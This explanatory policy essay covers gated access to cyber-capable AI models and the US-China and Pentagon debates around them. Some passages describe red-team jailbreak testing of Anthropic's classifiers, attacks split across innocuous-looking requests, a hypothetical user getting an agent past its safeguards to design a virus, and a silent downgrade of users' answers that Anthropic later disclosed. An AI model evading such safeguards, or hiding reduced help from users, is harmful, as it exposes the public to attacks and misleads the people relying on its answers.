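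Within a month, outside testing suggested that Mythos was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), and Mythos led only narrowly on one major test. The danger Anthropic described was therefore probably real, but Anthropic had only weak control over it from the start.

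Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

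Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. A partner would find a flaw, someone would write a fix, and users would install it before attackers got a model that could find the same flaw. Every step takes time, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program built into a huge range of devices, wrote that he was already spending hours a day on security reports. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In later tests by Anthropic, Mythos wrote an exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw in only 31 minutes. So the head start protects people who install updates quickly, but it may leave slower ones worse off.

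Anthropic's lead was also short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The public version of GPT-5.5 blocked dangerous requests, so attackers did not simply gain the same ability. From then on, the defenders' head start depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as on Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos Preview.

The launch announcement warned that AI-assisted attacks could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies", and it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. But the access terms applied far beyond those countries, also excluding criminals in the United States and nearly every honest company in the world.

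### The request in Singapore

In April, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff in Singapore and asked the company to change its policy so that China could have its Mythos model. Anthropic refused, The New York Times reported on 12 May. A summary in a Taiwanese newspaper, 自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), says the exchange took place at a conference held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. People outside government often use such meetings, which diplomats call track two dialogue, to test ideas before formal talks.

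The news alarmed the White House's National Security Council. Some officials saw the request as part of a broader Chinese effort to get the best American AI by any available route, and the newspaper found that more and more officials were comparing the rivalry to the nuclear arms race. There is little evidence of a plot. Someone trying to steal the tool would be unlikely to ask for it openly at a conference, and China has an ordinary reason to want a tool that finds software flaws, because its banks and hospitals run on the same flawed software as everyone else's. Anthropic didn't have to judge the motive, because its ownership rule already excluded any Chinese organisation.

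By August, Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as an offensive weapon, and they questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, adds that the officials were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American developers, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Anthropic describes Glasswing as defensive, but it has also said publicly that its staff had been discussing Mythos's offensive abilities with the US government since before the launch, so Chinese officials had some reason to worry.

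### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both used the same underlying model. In Fable, classifiers flagged requests that concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that showed signs of distillation, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

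Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity block. It planned a separate programme for selected biologists, who would get answers about biology and chemistry but not about hacking. Anthropic could thus give someone most of a model and withhold the parts that person had no professional reason to use. It also agreed to consult the US government about who else should get Mythos 5.

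The public release depended on the classifiers withstanding attacks. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats all the safeguards), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch in time. It also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, because an attacker can spread an operation over many requests that look harmless individually.

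Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had said no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic says the safeguards improved. Its test results support this, but the company was also losing sales to GPT-5.5, which gave it a commercial reason to find those results convincing.

### The hidden downgrade

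Anthropic promised to tell Fable users whenever its classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for distillation sent them to the weaker model. It made no such promise about another safeguard, which covered some work on advanced AI development. A researcher using Fable to help build an AI system could therefore get weaker help without knowing it. The company disclosed this only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document.

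AI researchers found the passage almost at once and were furious. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making the wrong trade-off and said it would make the switch visible, but it kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two reasons for keeping it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to create competing AI systems, a rule it called standard in the industry. It also cited national security. The United States and its allies have better chips and better software for getting the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to erode that advantage by, for example, optimising an adversary's chips.

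The chip argument has some merit. Export controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with fewer and weaker chips. If an American model could rewrite a rival's software so that those chips did much more work, it would partly undo the controls. A model capable enough to be worth withholding might well be able to do this.

That argument is weaker when the restriction applies to everybody. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese-controlled companies, so the safeguard could only add protection against those that hid their identity. To catch them, it also weakened the service for honest researchers in California. It protected Anthropic from American competitors too, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the motive was commercial. Hiding the downgrade made it harder for a disguised adversary to notice and work around, but a scientist could also mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the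 model's best.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. That would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would also help rivals catch up, which people who think the lead is vital want to prevent.

### OpenAI and Google vet their users

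OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It was meant for far more people than Glasswing, and by April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

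By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes it. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialists with tighter account controls, will try the exploit on a live system. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary model. The main difference was that it refused fewer requests, so OpenAI was withholding compliance with those requests from the public rather than a better model.

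In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each model responded in tests to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first previewed only to a small group at the US government's request, responded to 1.5 per cent of them. The version in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, responded to 2 per cent, even though OpenAI had removed its system-level cyber guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the upper tier, responded to 95 per cent. Most of the refusals apparently came from the model's own training, so removing the outer guardrails gave security teams in the lower tier little extra help with this kind of work.

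On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused the model in August but still released it, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and that OpenAI would not name the other organisations. In November the company added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model which it trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, also for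 approved users.

Google started later and with a smaller model. In July 2026 it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheap model trained further for security work, and limited it to governments and trusted partners. In September it opened a wider scheme, the Fairwind Program, with a newer version of the model and more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says the scheme gives defenders time to adapt before "bad actors" can exploit the new abilities. Google checks the backgrounds of applicant organisations, and partners may not share or resell access. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners must also track which employees use the model and how.

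Google's researchers tested how well three models could find flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, giving each the same number of attempts. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that the restricted model found 55 confirmed problems, ten of which neither of the other models caught. The ordinary 3.5 Flash, which anyone could buy, found 47, about 85 per cent as many. Exploiting flaws is harder than finding them, and the gap between the models may be much wider there. If it isn't, the companies' vetting protects a fairly small difference in capability.

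### What Anthropic still withheld in December 2026

In August Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products whose users don't interact with the model directly. A customer submits its software and gets back a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model towards an attack.

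Direct access also became easier to get. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a government photo ID, and the company aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission, and it allows up to 75 users per organisation. The highest tier allows 25 users and is for people who test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic and the US government review every application for that tier together.

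The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Public models have also been catching up with older restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the generally available Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards, scores 67.6 per cent on a set of simulated cyber operations, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had recently restricted to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic relies on the safeguards to keep the public model's stronger hacking skills out of reach.

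### Which restrictions are aimed at rivals

| Restriction | Withheld from | Enforcement | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights, 2019 | Everyone | Delayed publication | Preventing misuse |
| OpenAI's services, 2024 | Users in China and other unsupported places | Blocking by location | None beyond the lack of support |
| All Claude models, 2025 | Companies under the control of barred countries | Ownership rule | Preventing use by a rival, and copying |
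| Mythos models, 2026 | Everyone without approval | Selection and vetting | Mainly preventing misuse |
| Fable's cyber and biology skills, 2026 | The public | Classifiers | Preventing misuse |
| Fable's answers to suspected distillers, 2026 | Suspected copiers | Classifiers | Preventing copying |
| Fable's help with some AI development, 2026 | The public | Switch to a weaker model | Preventing use by a rival; protecting the business |
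| OpenAI's and Google's cyber models, 2026 | Everyone without approval | Vetting | Preventing misuse |

Most of the restrictions on the strongest models would remain even if China stopped being a rival. Anthropic would have little reason to keep its ownership rule, but it would still have to keep Mythos from criminals, and OpenAI and Google would still have to vet their users. This makes the restrictions a poor example of arms-race thinking, even though the companies and the government often describe them in those terms.

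Harmless users in the rival country are the hard cases. A Chinese hospital, for example, might want to find flaws in its own software and have no interest in attacking anyone. It already benefits when Glasswing's partners repair Linux, but nobody in the programme is likely to scan software that only Chinese hospitals use. Anthropic could in principle let the hospital submit its code and receive repairs without using Mythos itself. This would remove much of the risk that the company associates with direct access, but a Chinese intelligence agency could still pose as the hospital, submit code that American companies also run, and learn from the repairs where to attack.

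## The view that democracies must keep a lead

A rule that shuts out even a harmless Chinese hospital makes sense to people who think the first country to build very powerful AI will be able to dominate the rest. They want that country to be a democracy with a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the most dramatic case for this in June 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since developed it into a foreign policy, and Anthropic published its own version in May 2026.

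### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, perhaps in less than a year. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists working day and night, and could do decades of military research in a few years.

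Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but technology 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

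The comparison is incomplete because the coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training soldiers to use them, whereas AI scientists would at first produce only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the factories too, so his argument depends on a second forecast coming true.

Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator could do at home. Robot police would never refuse an order or join a coup, so a ruler who controlled them might never lose power. He says he wants to preserve societies that can argue and correct their mistakes because he doesn't know what the right values are. His argument does not depend on American values being superior.

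A lead is also supposed to make development safer. If the United States were two months ahead, it would risk losing its lead by stopping to fix a dangerous system. If it were two years ahead, it could pause for six months and still be in front. Aschenbrenner calls this being able to "cash in" part of the lead. He thinks a treaty could not replace this lead. In the 1980s, each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' head start in AI could be decisive, cheating would be far more tempting.

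Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts. This gave him a financial reason to want people to believe them, although the fund would also lose money if the forecasts were wrong.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, economic growth and peace. It also proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with other countries in return for their support.

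*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for long periods, and able to run as many copies at once. Amodei calls this a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027, each taking ten mental steps for every one a human takes. He argues that defences such as drones, better computer security or public education would work against a hostile country of geniuses only if comparably powerful AI ran them. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leader could keep extending its lead, and he wants to make sure that an autocracy does not reach powerful AI first.

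He also worries about democracies. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, but would let them use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Amodei sets out his most detailed plan for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he wrote after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other against hostile AI and would have to reject AI-powered repression, but would otherwise run their own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to become so attractive, and staying out so disadvantageous, that ideally the whole world would join.

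The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts this division of the world. He writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei's ban on repression is meant to restrain members too, but it isn't clear who would enforce it against the United States, which designs most of the chips and has the strongest models. When allied users lost Fable 5 in June 2026, their governments could do very little about it.

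### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

In January 2026 the US government was allowing the chip designer Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an interview at Davos on 20 January, Amodei called the sales "crazy" and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports.

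In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again used the nuclear comparison, this time against people who think America wins if the world runs on American technology. He likened their argument to selling nuclear weapons "and then bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing". His point is that market share is worth very little if the buyer can use the product to overpower the seller. He also says China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he thinks someone will very likely build the "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, during those years.

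The comparison does not show that a chip is a weapon. Unlike a bomb, which is ready to use when it arrives, a chip needs a data centre, electricity and skilled engineers before it produces anything, and many of the chips would do ordinary commercial work. The uranium ore that the United States and Britain tried to corner in the 1940s would be a closer parallel, although ore does not have the chips' wide range of commercial uses.

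China is also in a different position from a country buying its first bomb. It has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and its best AI models are not far behind American ones. On the day of Amodei's interview, the head of Google DeepMind said that China's technology was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei told the same audience that America was "many years ahead" in making chips. Both statements can be true, and the larger gap in chipmaking explains why people who want a long lead care so much about chips.

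In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that AI will reset geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". But when he discusses domestic regulation, he likens current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American air safety. He says more powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material. The two comparisons are consistent if the rules he wants are for current models and the purpose of denying China chips is to keep it from building more powerful ones.

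Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei was attacking one of his backers. But Anthropic would also gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Neither fact is strong evidence for or against his position.

### The premises of the 2028 paper

The *2028* paper contrasts two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and has a growing lead in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. About two weeks after Anthropic published the paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked it in his newsletter, ChinAI.

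Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Ding objects that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him throughout that such AI was two years away.

The joke is fair to the field but less fair to Anthropic. Amodei's earlier forecast runs through December 2027, and AI that arrived in 2027 would also have arrived by 2028. Anthropic also built Mythos Preview between the two forecasts, which gave it some new evidence of rapid progress. A reader commented under Ding's essay that Ding hardly considers whether AI might speed up its own development. Ding mentions this possibility, but only briefly.

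Anthropic can also support chip controls without being sure when the decisive period will come. Suppose the controls bring a gain *G* if it comes within a few years and a loss *L* if it comes much later. If *p* is the chance that it comes soon, the controls are worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is ten times the loss, *p* only has to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Zvi gives powerful AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and still supports the controls.

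Ding's best answer is that the loss from controls grows over time. They may push China to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that later controls cannot affect. Someone who thinks the date keeps slipping should therefore worry about imposing controls too early.

A related premise is that countries will put new AI abilities to use almost at once. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

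He also cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product using only code written by AI. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI. They also had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it, and an army would have far more to reorganise than three engineers did.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that some organisations will take years to adopt AI, but replies that businesses are adopting it much faster than any earlier technology and that new companies can replace the slow ones. Start-ups can't replace a slow army, however. Hacking supports Anthropic's case much better, because an intelligence agency needs only a small team to start using a model like Mythos Preview. Ding is probably right about logistics and the wider economy. The decisive window might therefore be short for cyberattacks and long for most other kinds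 of national power.

The paper's moral case is about repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people they rely on sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap from Chinese companies keeping pace in AI to repression spreading around the world. He compares this leap to the old belief that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country is run at home and doesn't show that the country threatens anyone else.

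Anthropic could reply that permanent tyranny over 1.4 billion people would be a catastrophe even if it never spread. That is true, but a lead would do little to prevent it. A government can read its citizens' messages with a model that is two years out of date, because its citizens don't have a better one. Withholding frontier models from China might delay automated repression by the length of the lead. The lead does much more to protect other countries, which can use their newer models to defend themselves.

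Anthropic worries that China could overcome a small deficit in its models by adopting AI faster. Ding's evidence suggests that China instead lags America in adopting technology. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and he finds that its armed forces use civilian technology less efficiently than America's do. Anthropic can answer that China now has a government programme to speed up adoption, and that its past record doesn't guarantee failure. But if Ding is right, near-equal models would be less dangerous than the paper's second scenario suggests.

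He also thinks the paper's two scenarios leave out most of what could happen. For example, the American company Perplexity lets subscribers use a Chinese model, so customers don't have to choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese system. This is a good objection to Anthropic's picture of the market, but it matters less to the military argument, which depends on who has the strongest model.

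Anthropic's plan for extending the lead depends on compute being the main bottleneck. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and blames smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation for keeping China close. Ding remarks that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is poorly placed to complain about copying through distillation, but hypocrisy would not make Anthropic's figures wrong.

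Aschenbrenner disagreed with Anthropic about whether chips were the main bottleneck. In 2024 he thought China could make good enough AI chips with older machinery, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China had added generating capacity in a decade roughly equal to the United States' total. He worried more that China would steal research secrets or a finished model. If he was right, the United States should prioritise guarding its laboratories over tightening chip controls, although Anthropic would support both.

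Anthropic thinks it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if policymakers close the loopholes. More compute lets a company run more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models then help design their successors. The argument is coherent but depends heavily on the last step. A small advantage could grow without much further help if AI greatly speeds up AI research, but otherwise the United States would have to win the lead again with each new generation of chips and models.

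Anthropic's paper warns that the word "race" implies a finish line, but it also describes the competition as "in large part a race for compute" and calls the present a potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity to secure the lead. These ideas are hard to reconcile unless an early advantage compounds, because no single year should matter so much in a contest that never ends.

Finally, Anthropic argues that a large lead will give the United States its best chance of useful safety talks with China. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate, especially if the two countries later need to monitor each other's chips to check an agreement. A defender of Anthropic's view can answer that a government which expects to win has no reason to accept limits, so a large American lead might make Beijing more interested in them. This assumes Beijing would see American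 limits as protection rather than as a way of keeping it behind. Ding grants that the controls might be worth the harm to diplomacy, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge that harm.

### After the lead is won

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and China doesn't get models as good as that year's American ones until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime democracies write the rules for AI, the lead deters aggression, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing. Anthropic doesn't say what the rules would be or why China would follow them once it had such models. It could answer that democracies would have better defences by then. Those defences might work against hacking, since a newer model can find and repair flaws first. They are less reassuring against biological weapons, where Amodei himself expects attackers to keep an advantage over defenders in *The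 Adolescence of Technology*.

Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He says that America took the same path with nuclear weapons, and that it is the "only path that's been shown to work".

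Nuclear history fits this view badly. The Baruch Plan failed while only America had the bomb, and the Nonproliferation Treaty came only once the superpowers could destroy each other. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviets refused in 1946 because they expected to catch up soon, as they did, while a country far behind in superintelligence could not expect to. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the nuclear case doesn't show that his path works.

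China would also have to trust the promise, and its officials would have good reason to doubt that it would last. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the United States would be strong enough to disarm its rivals, so only its own restraint would hold it to the deal. Other supporters of a lead want things that conflict with non-interference. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists.

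Amodei answers that the coalition would keep growing. He wants it to admit any country that meets its standards, and to contain and outcompete those that stay repressive. China could in principle join, but the Communist Party would first have to give up AI-powered repression. The Party might see this as a choice between giving up a means of staying in power and falling permanently behind.

A government in that position might decide to attack while it still could. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike, with each side tempted to disable the other's data centres before the other gains a permanent lead. He hopes the deal would prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear, and China would probably see defeat coming before then.

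## The view that a weapon this powerful belongs under state control

A government that fears a decisive weapon may also act against its owner at home. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued this in a March 2026 essay, "Anthropic and Alignment". If AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, he argued, no state will let a private company decide how to use it. Someone can accept this and still agree with Amodei that the United States should hold a long lead over China, but want elected officials in command of it.

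### The dispute with the Pentagon

Thompson was writing about Anthropic's contract to supply Claude to the Defense Department. Anthropic had done so since the Biden administration, and until early 2026 Claude was the only language model the department could use for classified work. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked briefly in the Trump administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that the administration reviewed and accepted these terms when it expanded the deal in July 2025.

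It later changed its mind and demanded that the contract permit "all lawful use". According to a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but kept those two. Officials said they objected to a supplier setting military policy, whether or not they wanted to do either thing soon. They also feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation. The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) says the contract did not allow a sudden cut-off.

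In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in government work. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had threatened to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though Ball thinks he almost certainly lacked the power to do so.

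The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, and probably in early December.

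### Thompson's argument

Thompson's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Laws hold only while someone with enough power enforces them.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea.
3. AI is on course to become such a capability, as Amodei himself keeps saying.
4. A company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a rival centre of power.
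5. No state will put up with that.

Thompson concludes that the United States has two options: either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei (quoted in Gruber 2026). He grants that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military, but argues that a government that believed the forecasts would act before models became that powerful.

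He also argues that the president should decide how the military uses its tools, because the president is elected and Amodei is not. This argument doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison, since it would apply equally to any company that supplies the military, even one that sells boots.

Thompson told the technology talk show TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article", meaning that it predicted what the government would do without approving of it. He regretted leaving out that caveat. By "intolerable" he meant intolerable to people with power. He shares Anthropic's concern about surveillance, thinks the supply-chain designation was probably too broad, and wants Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance.

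That disclaimer works for the argument about power, but less well for the one about elections. When Thompson says that preferring Amodei's judgement to that of Congress means giving up on democracy, he is clearly making a judgement of his own. Wiblin complains that Thompson slides in the essay from describing how powerful actors behave to telling people to accept it. Thompson later became harsher, and in a June article that Reece (2026) quotes, he accused Anthropic's leaders of effectively wanting "power over everything and everyone", though his March argument does not depend on that accusation.

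Thompson applies the same reasoning to China. If the United States gets extremely powerful AI and China doesn't, he says, China's best move may be to bomb TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. He would rather sell China chips that are a generation or two old and let Chinese companies have their own chips made in Taiwan, so that China would depend on Taiwan too. He lived there for nearly two decades and admits that this influences his view.

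Thompson also sees two differences between AI and the bomb. Inspectors can track and intercept nuclear material, but model weights are just a file. And the government funded the bomb from the start, whereas its AI contracts are worth single-digit billions of dollars and the industry's capital spending is approaching a trillion a year. Companies can sustain that spending only by selling to everyone. The second difference complicates his conclusion, because a state that took frontier AI for itself would lose the customers who pay for it, and would have to fund it another way or let its models fall behind.

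### Smith and the monopoly of force

The economics blogger Noah Smith reaches Thompson's conclusion with a shorter argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, because a government that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Amodei and many others in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so Smith thinks a company that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own a nuclear bomb.

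Smith, a friend of Amodei, argues that if Anthropic alone had a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies had one each, their chief executives would be warlords. He says AI companies must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting. Thompson says he was only predicting state control, but Smith openly endorses it.

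But a state can have a monopoly of force without owning every company that makes weapons or dictating what each one sells. Private firms build missiles, and governments control who may buy and fire them. Anthropic was refusing to supply two services, and refusing to help with surveillance doesn't give a company soldiers or territory. Smith could answer that a missile maker has no launch crews, while the owner of a superintelligence would have a working weapon at hand every day. That's a good answer for the system he imagines, but a poor description of Claude in March 2026, which the Pentagon replaced with a competitor's model.

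Smith also worries about what members of the public could do with AI. He imagines an angry teenager who gets past an AI agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. He asks why society bans private tanks but lets anyone use such an agent, though he accepts that some dangerous machines, such as cars, are too useful to restrict like guns. This is a case for licensing, and it would apply equally to a government-owned model sold to the public, so it gives the Pentagon no particular claim to decide what Claude does.

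### Property, process and Congress

Ball concedes that it sounds wrong for a company to limit what the military does, but he says suppliers do it all the time. A satellite company may forbid use of its service in certain countries, and a jet's maker may certify it only for certain conditions. Anthropic's limits strike him as more like policy than engineering, and he thinks the military probably should not have agreed to them. In his view, the remedy was to cancel the contract and tell other contractors not to accept such terms.

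Ball is alarmed by the punishment. He sees no difference in principle between this case and one in which the Pentagon threatened to brand Google a supply-chain risk if it refused to sell everyone's search history. If the government can ruin a company for declining a sale, he argues, private property is secure only until an official wants it. He also warns readers not to assume that "democratic" control means government control.

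Thompson could reply that states override property rights when they feel threatened. That may be true, but it wouldn't refute Ball, because he is arguing about which rights Americans should defend, and people can defend a right even if they expect the state to override it.

Wiblin has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, so critics called him a hypocrite for siding with Anthropic. He answers that people can support a process and still object to its results. For example, someone can think cities should control zoning and also think the mayor is wrong to block all new housing. He responds to the charge that Anthropic was undemocratic by citing a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans backed companies that restrict military use of AI as said the military should use it however it wants. The poll doesn't give Anthropic authority, but it weakens the claim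 that the Pentagon's demand is the will of the people.

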